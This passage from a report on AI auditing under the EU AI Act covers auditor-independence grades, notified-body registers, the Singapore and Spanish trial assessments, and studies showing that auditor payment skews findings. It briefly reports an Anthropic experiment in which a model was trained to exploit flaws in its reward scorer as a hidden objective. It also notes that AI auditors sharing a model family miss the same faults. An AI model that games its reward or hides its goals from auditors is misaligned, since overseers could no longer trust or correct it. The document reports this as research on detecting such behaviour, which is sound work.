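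Outsiders could find these weaknesses because the audit reports were published. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of 19 platforms and search engines without needing anyone's permission. No researcher could do the same with ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports. The main practical obstacle to using the published reports is their length, as the first round came to almost 3,000 pages. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library, built by its publisher, that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and check the answers against the cited pages.

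This kind of audit will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The preamble to the 2026 amendment calls the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are, or are part of, such services. The public will therefore be able to read an outside auditor's opinion on ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA, though that opinion will not cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

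### A proposal to grade the auditor's independence

Even when a report is published, readers may not be able to tell how far to trust the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every audit of an AI agent report three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much AI technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering.

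| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared AI technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | Different vendor and tools | Signed records that nobody can alter later without detection |
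| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI, or checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the helpline software became an agent that offered refunds to angry customers. A laboratory that the company pays would get a 2 for control. If the laboratory used another vendor's AI for its tests, it would get a 2 for technology as well. But if it relied on the company's ordinary logs, the evidence would get a 1, and so would the audit as a whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 for high-risk systems. They point out that Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs but not protection against tampering.

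The grade for shared technology addresses a problem that conflict-of-interest rules don't cover, which is that an AI audit tool may miss the same faults as the agent it audits. Suppose the agent and the tool each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1), so the tool catches 90% of what the agent missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both miss about 5% (0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the tool catches only about half of what the agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive that correlation from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones.

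In their model, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI as the audited agent catches and reports 8.9% of the hardest type of fault. An in-house team with different AI and tamper-resistant records catches and reports 51.6%. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured in real audits, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. They still give customers a good reason to ask which AI tools an auditor used.

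The proposal has two weaknesses as a label for AI Act assessments. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies the top grade for control, but they define that grade as only for auditors whom a third party appoints and pays. Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, so a 2 would be more accurate. The grades also do not measure what the auditor examined. The proposal adds a separate statement of scope for each important record, which says whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from and what the auditor left out. Readers could learn from it that a test excluded callers over 80, but an audit that never looked for bias could still get a high grade.

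Publishing three numbers and a statement of scope would reveal no source code or recordings, so most of the reasons for confidentiality do not apply. If a provider objects to naming the models it uses, the proposal limits the technology grade to 1. ISO/IEC 42006 regulates auditors' impartiality but not the other two subjects. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that certification bodies could start reporting all three grades now.

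## What public registers show about assessors and certificates

As of June 2026, nine of the 27 EU member states had named an authority that can designate notified bodies under the AI Act. It is unclear whether any country has designated a body since then, and a claim that Germany already had several notified bodies in April 2026 is almost certainly wrong. No public register covers every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

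### How many countries have a notifying authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Three counts from 2026 each measure a different aspect of their progress.

| Date | Count by | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | European Parliamentary Research Service | 8 of 27 | Member states with a contact point for market surveillance on the Commission's list |
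| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 9 of 27 | Member states that had named both kinds of authority |
| 1 September 2026 | Cabas Arráiz | 28 | Notifying authorities in 30 countries |

In the June count, nine EU countries had appointed both authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the AI Act, they were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy was among them. Another 12 had draft laws, had announced their plans or had appointed one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither.

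The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) took its figure from the European Commission's list *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which doesn't cover notifying authorities. The list names eight contact points and marks three of them, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. It has no entry for Denmark or Finland, although both had passed the necessary laws, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a country has no authority.

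*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 28 notifying authorities, but some countries have several. Finland and Ireland have four each and Slovenia has five, so these three countries could account for 13 of the 28. The paper's database also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It has 72 entries for authorities of all kinds. Binding laws or other primary sources support 60 of them, and the other 12 may include authorities that governments have only proposed.

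The number of countries has probably risen since June. Germany's implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, in July. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur a notifying authority. Poland's lower house approved a similar law in June.

The gaps matter to the fictional laboratory that wants to assess the helpline software, because it has to apply in the country where it is established. In June 2026, a laboratory in Denmark could have applied to the Agency for Digital Government, but one in Austria had no authority to apply to. A laboratory in Slovenia would first have had to find out which of the five authorities deals with emotion recognition. Such delays in its own country affect the helpline company less, because it can hire a notified body from any member state.

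### The claim about German notified bodies

Compliance Kit's glossary page *Notified Body* lists four notified bodies for the German-speaking countries as of April 2026: TÜV Süd AI Conformity, TÜV Rheinland AI Quality Assurance, DEKRA, and the VDE Testing and Certification Institute. If that were true, the helpline company could already choose between several assessors.

Germany's legislative timetable makes the claim very hard to believe. In April 2026, the law naming the country's notifying authority was still a draft, which the cabinet had adopted in February. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute noted that both chambers of parliament had yet to pass it. Austria had no notifying authority either.

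TÜV-Verband, the inspection companies' own association, also treated notification as work still to be done. In a 10 July press release, which Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reproduces, it called for Germany to set up effective notification processes quickly. If Germany had already designated four bodies, the association would probably have mentioned them instead of asking for the process to begin.

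The glossary also wrongly places the product laws in Annex II of the AI Act, where the Commission's 2021 proposal had them. The final Act lists them in Annex I. The glossary gives a price of €30,000 to €300,000 and a duration of six to nine months for assessing a diagnostic tool under both medical device law and the AI Act. These figures can't come from completed assessments by designated German bodies, so they aren't a reliable basis for a company's budget.

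The confusion probably arose because some of these companies are notified bodies under other laws. Dekra Certification, for instance, has been designated for in vitro diagnostics since 2019. The Bundesnetzagentur says Germany plans to extend the scope of existing notified bodies to AI in their product sectors, but only if those bodies apply.

Private certification could cause the same misunderstanding. In November 2026 the TÜV companies presented their first joint programme for certifying AI, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. A company doesn't have to be a notified body to sell such certificates, and the certificates cannot replace an assessment under Annex VII.

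### Reading the Commission's list

The Commission's public list of notified bodies settles such claims. The helpline company should look for its assessor under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, and check that the entry includes codes AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0202 for machine learning on audio. An entry under the medical device or radio equipment law is not enough.

The registers probably contain few AI Act entries so far. In November 2025 the European Commission reported that its consultations had revealed delays in designating national authorities and assessors. The 22 codes have existed only since the 2026 amendment took effect in late July, so earlier entries could not have used them.

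Some systems could have an assessor even if the AI Act list were empty. For example, a manufacturer of diagnostic software could use a body notified under product laws, because of the transitional rule for such bodies. Those bodies have little reason to apply early, since they can apply as late as January 2028.

Biometric systems have no such rule. If no body on the list has code AIB 0203, nobody can issue the helpline company's certificate. This case is also more urgent, because the duties for biometric systems start eight months before those for products.

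### The bottleneck in medical devices

The EU has required assessors to obtain new designations before, under two regulations adopted in April 2017. One covers medical devices and the other covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Brennan (2019), in *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR*, reports that the first designated body for in vitro diagnostics appeared in October 2019, two and a half years after the regulation was adopted. By then, experts were already warning of a shortage of assessors.

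The same interval, counted from the adoption of the AI Act in June 2024, would end in mid-December 2026, so a short or empty list would not be unusual now. But the AI Act leaves less time between the first designation and the rules taking effect. The in vitro rules took effect in May 2022, more than two and a half years after the first designation. If the first AI Act body appeared this month, providers of biometric systems would have only about a year.

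Member states have now designated 51 bodies under the medical device regulation, but only 19 under the one for in vitro diagnostics. Many tests that manufacturers could previously approve themselves now need an outside assessor, so demand for assessors grew before supply did. In response, the EU moved the deadline for many older medical devices in 2023 from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. It has also extended the transition for in vitro tests several times, in some cases to the end of 2029.

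Team-NB's members went through that process, and in October 2025 they warned that too few assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The comparison is limited because the Act sends only a small group of biometric systems to notified bodies, and most of the products that need one already have an assessor. But a small market can also fail to attract assessors. A laboratory has to pay for specialists, insurance and an application before it earns anything, and providers may stop needing it once the harmonised standards are complete.

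The number of bodies is also a poor measure of capacity. One body may employ hundreds of assessors and another a dozen, and the list doesn't show how many assessors each body has or how many more clients it can take. For AI, a few large bodies with the right codes could be more useful than 20 small ones that all specialise in medical images.

### Time limits for medical device assessments

Medical device manufacturers have also complained that assessments are slow and unpredictable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times for notified bodies under the two medical regulations. It applies from 25 February 2027, but the time limits don't cover an assessment if the manufacturer and the notified body signed an agreement for it before that date.

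| Stage | Maximum time | Pauses allowed while the manufacturer responds |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the application and signing of the contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Audit of the quality management system | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site audited |
| Review of the technical documentation | 90 days | 4 |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 |

Under the most common procedure, the audit and the documentation review run in parallel, so the time limits add up to 170 days (30 + 120 + 20), or about five and a half months.

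Pauses can make the total time much longer. The clock stops when the notified body asks the manufacturer to correct a problem or answer a question, and restarts after the reply. The two sides agree on the length of each pause, but the regulation sets no maximum. If the notified body paused its audit of a diagnostic program four times for 45 days each, the process would take 350 days and still meet every limit. Waiting for an opinion from an expert panel or the European Medicines Agency also stops the clock, but doesn't count towards the permitted number of pauses.

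A notified body has 30 days to review a planned change to an approved device, 90 more if further checks are needed, and 20 to issue a supplement to the certificate. An important correction to an AI program could therefore take 140 days to approve, not counting pauses. This gives manufacturers another reason to describe expected updates in advance, where the law allows it.

If a notified body misses a time limit, it must still reach a decision, and it can't refuse a certificate merely because it ran out of time. The limits should make planning easier, but they don't increase the number of assessors. A body with too few staff could still turn clients away, or meet the limits by checking less closely.

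These limits do not apply to the helpline company, because the AI Act sets no maximum time for an assessment under Annex VII. If its assessment took the same 170 days, the company would have to apply by mid-June 2027 to have its certificate by 2 December. The regulation doesn't mention the AI Act, so it is unclear whether a notified body assessing diagnostic software must fit the additional AI checks into the same limits. If it must, a manufacturer would need to apply by mid-February 2028 to finish before the product duties start that August, even if the assessment is never paused.

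The regulation also requires disclosures that the AI Act does not. Starting in April 2028, each medical device body must publish a yearly report on how long its assessments took and their median cost. Before an assessment, it must give the manufacturer a cost estimate that lists the audit and the documentation review separately, and it must explain any later increase of more than 10%. A provider choosing an assessor for biometric AI will have no comparable figures unless assessors publish them voluntarily.

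### Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is unknown. ISO's annual survey and the accreditation bodies' registers cover only accredited certification, so at best they give a minimum count.

Accredited certifiers are hard to count because each accreditation body keeps its own list. A certifier accredited in both the United States and India would appear on two lists, so adding up the national totals would count it twice. The lists also don't show how much work each certifier does, so one that had issued 200 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would count the same as one that had issued none.

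Large AI companies usually announce their certificates themselves. The announcements are more useful for their scope than for the certificate's existence:

- **Amazon Web Services** announced an accredited certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, the assistant Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and transcribe speech.
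- **Anthropic** announced in January 2025 that the certification body Schellman, which ANAB accredits, had certified its AI management system.
- **Microsoft** announced a certificate in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its assistants for office work.

Amazon and Microsoft sell many other AI products that these certificates did not cover. Companies can extend a certificate's scope later, so a customer would need to ask for the current certificate to see whether it covers the product it wants to buy. All three certificates were issued before July 2025, when the final rules for AI auditors came out.

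### Refusals, lenient auditors and changes of auditor

A list of valid certificates leaves out the applicants who failed. Suppose two notified bodies have each issued 95 certificates. One received 100 applications and the other 190, so the first refused 5% and the second refused 50%. The public list would make them look equally strict. The notifying authorities will know the refusal rates but don't have to publish them.

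Refusal rates would help, but they would need careful interpretation. If an assessment body became known as strict, weak applicants might avoid it, and its refusal rate would fall without any change in its standards. Another might reject few applicants because it specialises in experienced companies. To judge the quality of the assessments, someone would have to examine a sample of the files or have a second assessor test the same systems.

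The medical device reports will have a similar weakness. If a body finishes in 90 days, readers won't be able to tell from its median cost whether it was well organised or superficial.

Registers also give little information about why a client changed auditor. If the hiring firm's first certification body found a major nonconformity in how it tests releases, the firm could let the audit lapse and hire a second certifier. A customer who looked up the new certificate would see a valid entry with a recent date, just as they would if the firm had switched to save money. To learn why the firm switched, the customer would have to ask it for its earlier audit reports.

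## What trial assessments of AI systems have found

Several trials have shown that an outside tester can examine a working AI system in a few weeks. They provide much less evidence of how many systems would pass an assessment under the AI Act, because the organisers published almost no results for individual systems. Companies also faced no consequences for doing badly.

The first designs for such assessments were untested. In 2022, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues published *capAI*, a procedure for checking AI systems against the draft AI Act. The evidence comes from later trials on real products, mainly in Singapore and Spain.

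### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In 2025 a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist firms, one of which only gave advice. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nearly all the applications were already in use, some only by selected users. The applications included an airport chatbot, a program that summarises medical reports for a hospital, and a tool that screens job applicants.

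The pilot required testers to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and to test the application itself. Checks of procedures, which make up most of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, did not count.

Most testers used their own software platforms. Installing these inside the client's network was difficult in the time available, so testers typically sent queries through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) or worked on data the client had exported. In at least two cases, the client gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the application used for testing.

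Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. Deciding what to test took much of that time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

A sample of that size finds common faults but easily misses rare ones. If an application fails on 1% of queries, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%. In a guest article in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 random prompts would miss such a fault 37% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

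Testers also used inputs that were likely to cause failures. Resaro, for example, introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant. This method finds more faults per query, but a buyer cannot use the resulting failure rate to estimate how often the assistant will fail in normal use.

The applicant-screening tool is the closest match to the fictional hiring firm's program, and in the EU it would be a high-risk system. Its tester, Fairly AI, chose to measure impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The report does not include the real tool's ratios because the organisers chose not to see any test results.

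They did record what got in the testers' way.

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited access through the API | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions | 5 |
| No detailed view of the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Getting time with experts in the subject | 4 |
| Different answers to the same input | 3 |

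The shortage of test data matters most for the AI Act because a notified body can't run its own tests well without realistic data that the company did not choose.

Grading the answers was also difficult. Most testers had a large language model do some of the grading, usually with human reviewers checking a sample. Leigh Bates of PwC, another of the testing firms, warns that the grading model may be biased if it belongs to the same model family as the application, although PwC had not seen this happen. An average score can also hide a serious error. If a summary of a colonoscopy gets everything right except the number of polyps, it will still score highly on a metric that weights all facts equally.

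The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that pilot participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome. The pilot could not establish how much testers' results differ now. Two firms tested an airport chatbot, but they used different methods. One mapped how it responded to attempts to elicit harmful content, and the other simulated large numbers of realistic but unusual requests.

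The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 further cases for 2026, including an AI agent for hiring and a job-matching service. Participants had also asked for testers to be accredited. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that a certification scheme would start by the third quarter of the year.

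### Spain's sandbox and smaller European pilots

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop or test a product under the guidance of the authorities. In August 2025, Spain had the only AI Act sandbox in operation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

The systems in Spain's trial were much closer to the Act's high-risk categories than those in Singapore's. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, names the 12 systems the ministry provisionally selected from 44 applications. They include a program that ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs, face recognition for crowds, credit scoring, and a voice assistant that monitors patients by telephone. Eleven systems completed the programme in June 2026.

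The companies in the sandbox did much of the assessing themselves. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls the sandbox a "theoretical testing environment". Each company worked through 12 checklists, on subjects such as data, human oversight and quality management. It rated how difficult each suggested measure would be and how fully it had documented and implemented the measure. A spreadsheet turned the answers into a plan for closing the gaps. Officials evaluated any alternative measures a company proposed.

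Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this method can reveal a missing procedure but doesn't require an outsider to test the AI system.

The sandbox also included a simulated conformity assessment, which would be the most useful part for judging Annex VII, but the ministry's closing statements contain no findings about individual systems. The English version, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), calls the final phase "verification of compliance", whereas the Spanish one, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), refers to support for compliance, which fits AESIA's description better. The diplomas the ministry handed out at the end are therefore not evidence that the 11 systems met the Act's requirements.

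The main product was a set of guides for companies, including AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*. The authorities also gained experience. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2025) lists the data protection agency, the central bank and the aviation safety agency among those involved, and some of their staff may later have to supervise such systems.

A smaller European pilot did include a technical test. *MARLA* (2026) describes how EUSAiR, a project that runs sandbox pilots, worked with Covenance, an Italian start-up that uses AI agents to help companies comply with regulations. Covenance's system was not high-risk, but the company asked for a check of its accuracy and robustness under Article 15 anyway. The testers accessed the system remotely through an API and gave Covenance and the project team graphs with written comments. The pilot raised the question of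 whether sandbox rules take enough account of small companies' resources. If they don't, sandbox evidence will mostly reflect what richer participants can afford to test.

German work has so far contributed more to designing assessments than to evidence about their results. In April 2026, ZEVEDI (2026), a research centre in Hesse, reported on a sandbox pilot project but did not settle which functions an AI Act sandbox should have. The publicly funded MISSION KI initiative developed a voluntary quality standard for AI below the high-risk level, so trials of it cover systems that do not need a notified body.

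### What deeper access changes

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending queries to a system and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so good results on some reveal little about the rest. With only this access, the auditor also can't examine components separately or see why a failure occurred, which makes it hard to recommend a remedy.

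Casper and colleagues called for two further kinds of access. "White-box" access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations and retrain it to see what it can do. "Outside-the-box" access lets the auditor see the training data, code and documentation. They responded to companies' worries about leaks by saying that auditors could work on the company's premises or through restricted interfaces.

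*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that later tested part of this argument. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered this hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not discover it.

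This result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from a single comparison of four teams. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the result does not show which of the two they needed. The difference matters because Annex VII gives a notified body access to the data much more readily than to the model.

Two of the Singapore tests show the value of something in between. The hospital program reads a patient's reports, extracts key facts, and recommends when the patient should have another examination. The tester, SoftServe, began by comparing the final output with an expert's answer. It then added two checks:

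1. It compared the extracted facts with the facts that an expert had found in the same reports.
2. It ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline and compared the outcome with the correct recommendation.

The first check would show whether the program had overlooked a polyp. If it had found the polyp but recommended the wrong interval, the error would be in a later step. A test of the final output alone could not distinguish these two errors. The extra checks used ordinary scripts, so they did not depend on another language model's judgement.

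In the other case, the tester Advai attacked a program that checks messages for scams in several steps. Because Advai knew what each step passed to the next, it could aim its attacks more precisely.

Neither tester needed the model's parameters to get these intermediate results. A notified body could probably get the same kind of results under its right to require further evidence or tests, without meeting the strict conditions for access to the model. The helpline company could make this easier by building its software to let an assessor see what each step produced.

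### How far the trials bear on Annex VII

The trials covered different parts of an Annex VII assessment, and nobody has published results for all of them from the same system.

| Part of the assessment | Closest evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality management system | Self-assessments in the Spanish sandbox | Whether outside auditors would have agreed |
| Review of the technical documentation | The simulated assessment in Spain | How many systems would have passed |
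| Access to training, validation and test data | The Anthropic experiment | Whether it helps as much with ordinary commercial software |
| Further tests by the assessor | Tests in Singapore and by EUSAiR | Whether two assessors would reach the same result |
| Access to the model | The Anthropic experiment | How often assessors will need it |
| Refusal of a certificate | None | How companies will respond, and how firmly assessors will insist |

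Participants in the trials volunteered, and companies that expect to do badly have little reason to take part. In the Singapore trial, deployers also chose which risks mattered. They chose inaccuracy and poor robustness by far the most often, for 15 applications, and unfair bias for five. Some risks that deployers considered important were not tested for lack of time. A notified body, by contrast, has to cover all of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, whatever the provider prefers.

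The Spanish participants were not a representative sample. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), they were selected to cover a variety of high-risk systems so that the authorities could learn about many sectors. The group included only one credit-scoring program, so even complete results would not have shown how well such programs generally comply.

The trials had no consequences for the companies, which could affect the findings in either direction. A company that can't be refused a certificate may show a tester its weakest component to get useful advice, and may put little effort into preparing data and documents. The confidentiality restrictions in Singapore arose even though nothing was at stake, so they will probably be harder to overcome when a test could keep a product off the market.

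### How notified bodies assess AI in medical devices

Assessments of medical devices do have consequences, and the notified bodies in this field already review AI.

Notified bodies start with the manufacturer's evidence. An article by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, mentions a questionnaire on medical AI that Team-NB published with the German notified bodies' alliance. The ECA Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* summarises similar guidance from notified bodies. That guidance covers the whole life of the software, from development and data management to monitoring after sale and decommissioning, and includes a detailed list of questions.

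According to the guidance, self-learning systems are difficult to certify unless their technical documentation includes suitable tests to validate their safety. BSI, a British notified body group, nevertheless offers reviews both for systems that stop learning before sale and for those that continue to learn afterwards.

BSI's first review of the AI in a device usually takes two days, in addition to the rest of the device's assessment, according to slides from BSI (2025). The Singapore figure of 50 to 100 hours is not directly comparable because it includes the client's work and the time spent designing tests. Two days would give a specialist time to read and question the test reports, but little time to build a new data set and run independent tests.

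A notified body can do its own testing if the manufacturer's evidence is weak. BSI's *Shaping trust in AI* (2023) lists laboratory facilities for testing data sets and models in such cases. Medtech Insight's *Are Notified Bodies AI-Ready?* reports that BSI partnered with Citadel AI, a Japanese firm, to help it assess complex AI devices. BSI's AI regulatory lead told a conference covered by RAPS that BSI had also been recruiting AI experts as technical reviewers and building capacity since March 2021. Such preparation is easier for a large group than for the small laboratory that wants to assess the helpline software. At the same conference, the moderator said that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act.

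Access to data is a practical problem even for experienced assessors. Team-NB points out that patient data require security measures and data protection agreements on both sides, whether the assessor receives a copy or views the data remotely. It fears that these requirements may be too demanding. If they are, assessors could end up relying on the manufacturer's summaries, even though the law gives them a right to the data.

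### How assessors use AI in their own work

Notified bodies have begun to use AI to read the files they assess. In May 2025, regulators and notified bodies said at an industry conference that they were still evaluating such tools and warned that the tools made errors (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Euro Convergence*). Some of these tools were in use a year later.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, describes a tool that the German notified body TÜV SÜD trained on documents volunteered by manufacturers. It checks whether a file is complete, whether its passages are consistent, and whether the manufacturer has cited the right standards. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD thinks the tool is mainly useful for simple tasks like these. The French notified body GMED first built an online portal for applications and is now deciding where to add AI. It is discussing how to analyse manufacturers' data without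 moving the data out of the manufacturers' systems, partly because of cybersecurity.

Faster reading with AI appeals to assessors because they have backlogs and will soon have legal time limits for medical devices. But it can also create work for manufacturers. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated the 2026 discussion, said he could tell when auditors had started using AI because their questions became more polished and more numerous. Each question takes up a manufacturer's time, even if it doesn't concern a real fault.

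Vollebregt also said that qualified staff must approve every finding and decision, and that the notified body must validate its tools, record which version it used and permanently delete confidential data it no longer needs. According to Vollebregt, a person has to make the certification decision because the law is based on the qualification of people, not AI models. Fischer added that this person should rely on the actual documents, not an AI summary.

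This last rule may be the hardest to follow. Tom Patten of GMED warned that people look for the easiest way to work and that AI offers a very convenient one. An assessor with several hundred pages to review will be tempted to read the summary first and open only the documents flagged in it.

The risk grows when manufacturers use AI to write those documents. An audience member asked who would be liable if an AI tool put an error into a manufacturer's file, the notified body missed it, and the device then caused harm. Vollebregt and Patten said the people who submit the file and the manufacturer would be responsible, but assigning responsibility doesn't help anyone find the error. TÜV SÜD is also considering having its AI communicate directly with a manufacturer's AI. If both relied on similar models, they could miss the same errors, and the human assessor would notice them only by going back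 to the data.

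## How choosing and paying the auditor affects the findings

A company that needs an AI audit normally chooses and pays its assessor, whether that is a notified body or an ISO certification body. In a field experiment with environmental auditors in India, the same arrangement produced many false reports, and a package of reforms prevented about 80% of them. This result probably carries over to the parts of an AI assessment that someone can remeasure, but it is less clear how far it applies to matters of judgement.

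### The Gujarat experiment

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The firm sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

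The study covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
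| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and at the same place in the plant. Near the end of the second year, they also measured a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had reported that 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the college staff found that 59% did.

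Some firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the reformed system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the difference.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic pollution in untreated wastewater, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between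 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There are separate signs that pay for accuracy and repeat measurements helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. At plants under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately soon after someone had repeated their measurements there. There is no such evidence for random assignment or central payment alone.

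### The payer and the audit team in supply chains

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a much larger study, examined audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. It covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, all by the same auditing company. The audits reported an average of 6.5 violations each, such as blocked emergency exits or failure to pay the minimum wage.

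| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all female, not all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, not all male | 7% more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |

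Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though the increase levelled off with time. The contrast between training and degrees matters for AI auditors because ISO/IEC 42006 asks for both education and specific training. The courses in the study taught practical skills, such as detecting a manipulated payroll. An AI equivalent might teach auditors to find errors in test results.

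The study compared audits of the same factory over time, which rules out many other explanations, such as a factory's size. But nobody chose the payer at random. The brand usually decided who paid, and although the auditing company said the decision did not depend on a factory's record, the researchers could not confirm this from the data. They also had no repeat inspections to compare with the audits, so they could not tell whether a longer list of violations was more accurate.

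The 8% difference is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat result, and the two measure different things. But the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, so the difference suggests that payment can affect the findings even when the audited company has little control over the audit.

Stricter reporting also helps only if someone acts on it. In another study of supply-chain audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the auditors were highly trained and the monitoring was cooperative, especially when both were true. The ban on consultancy limits how far AI assessors can cooperate, because they may explain a finding clearly but may not design the solution.

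### What AI auditors have said

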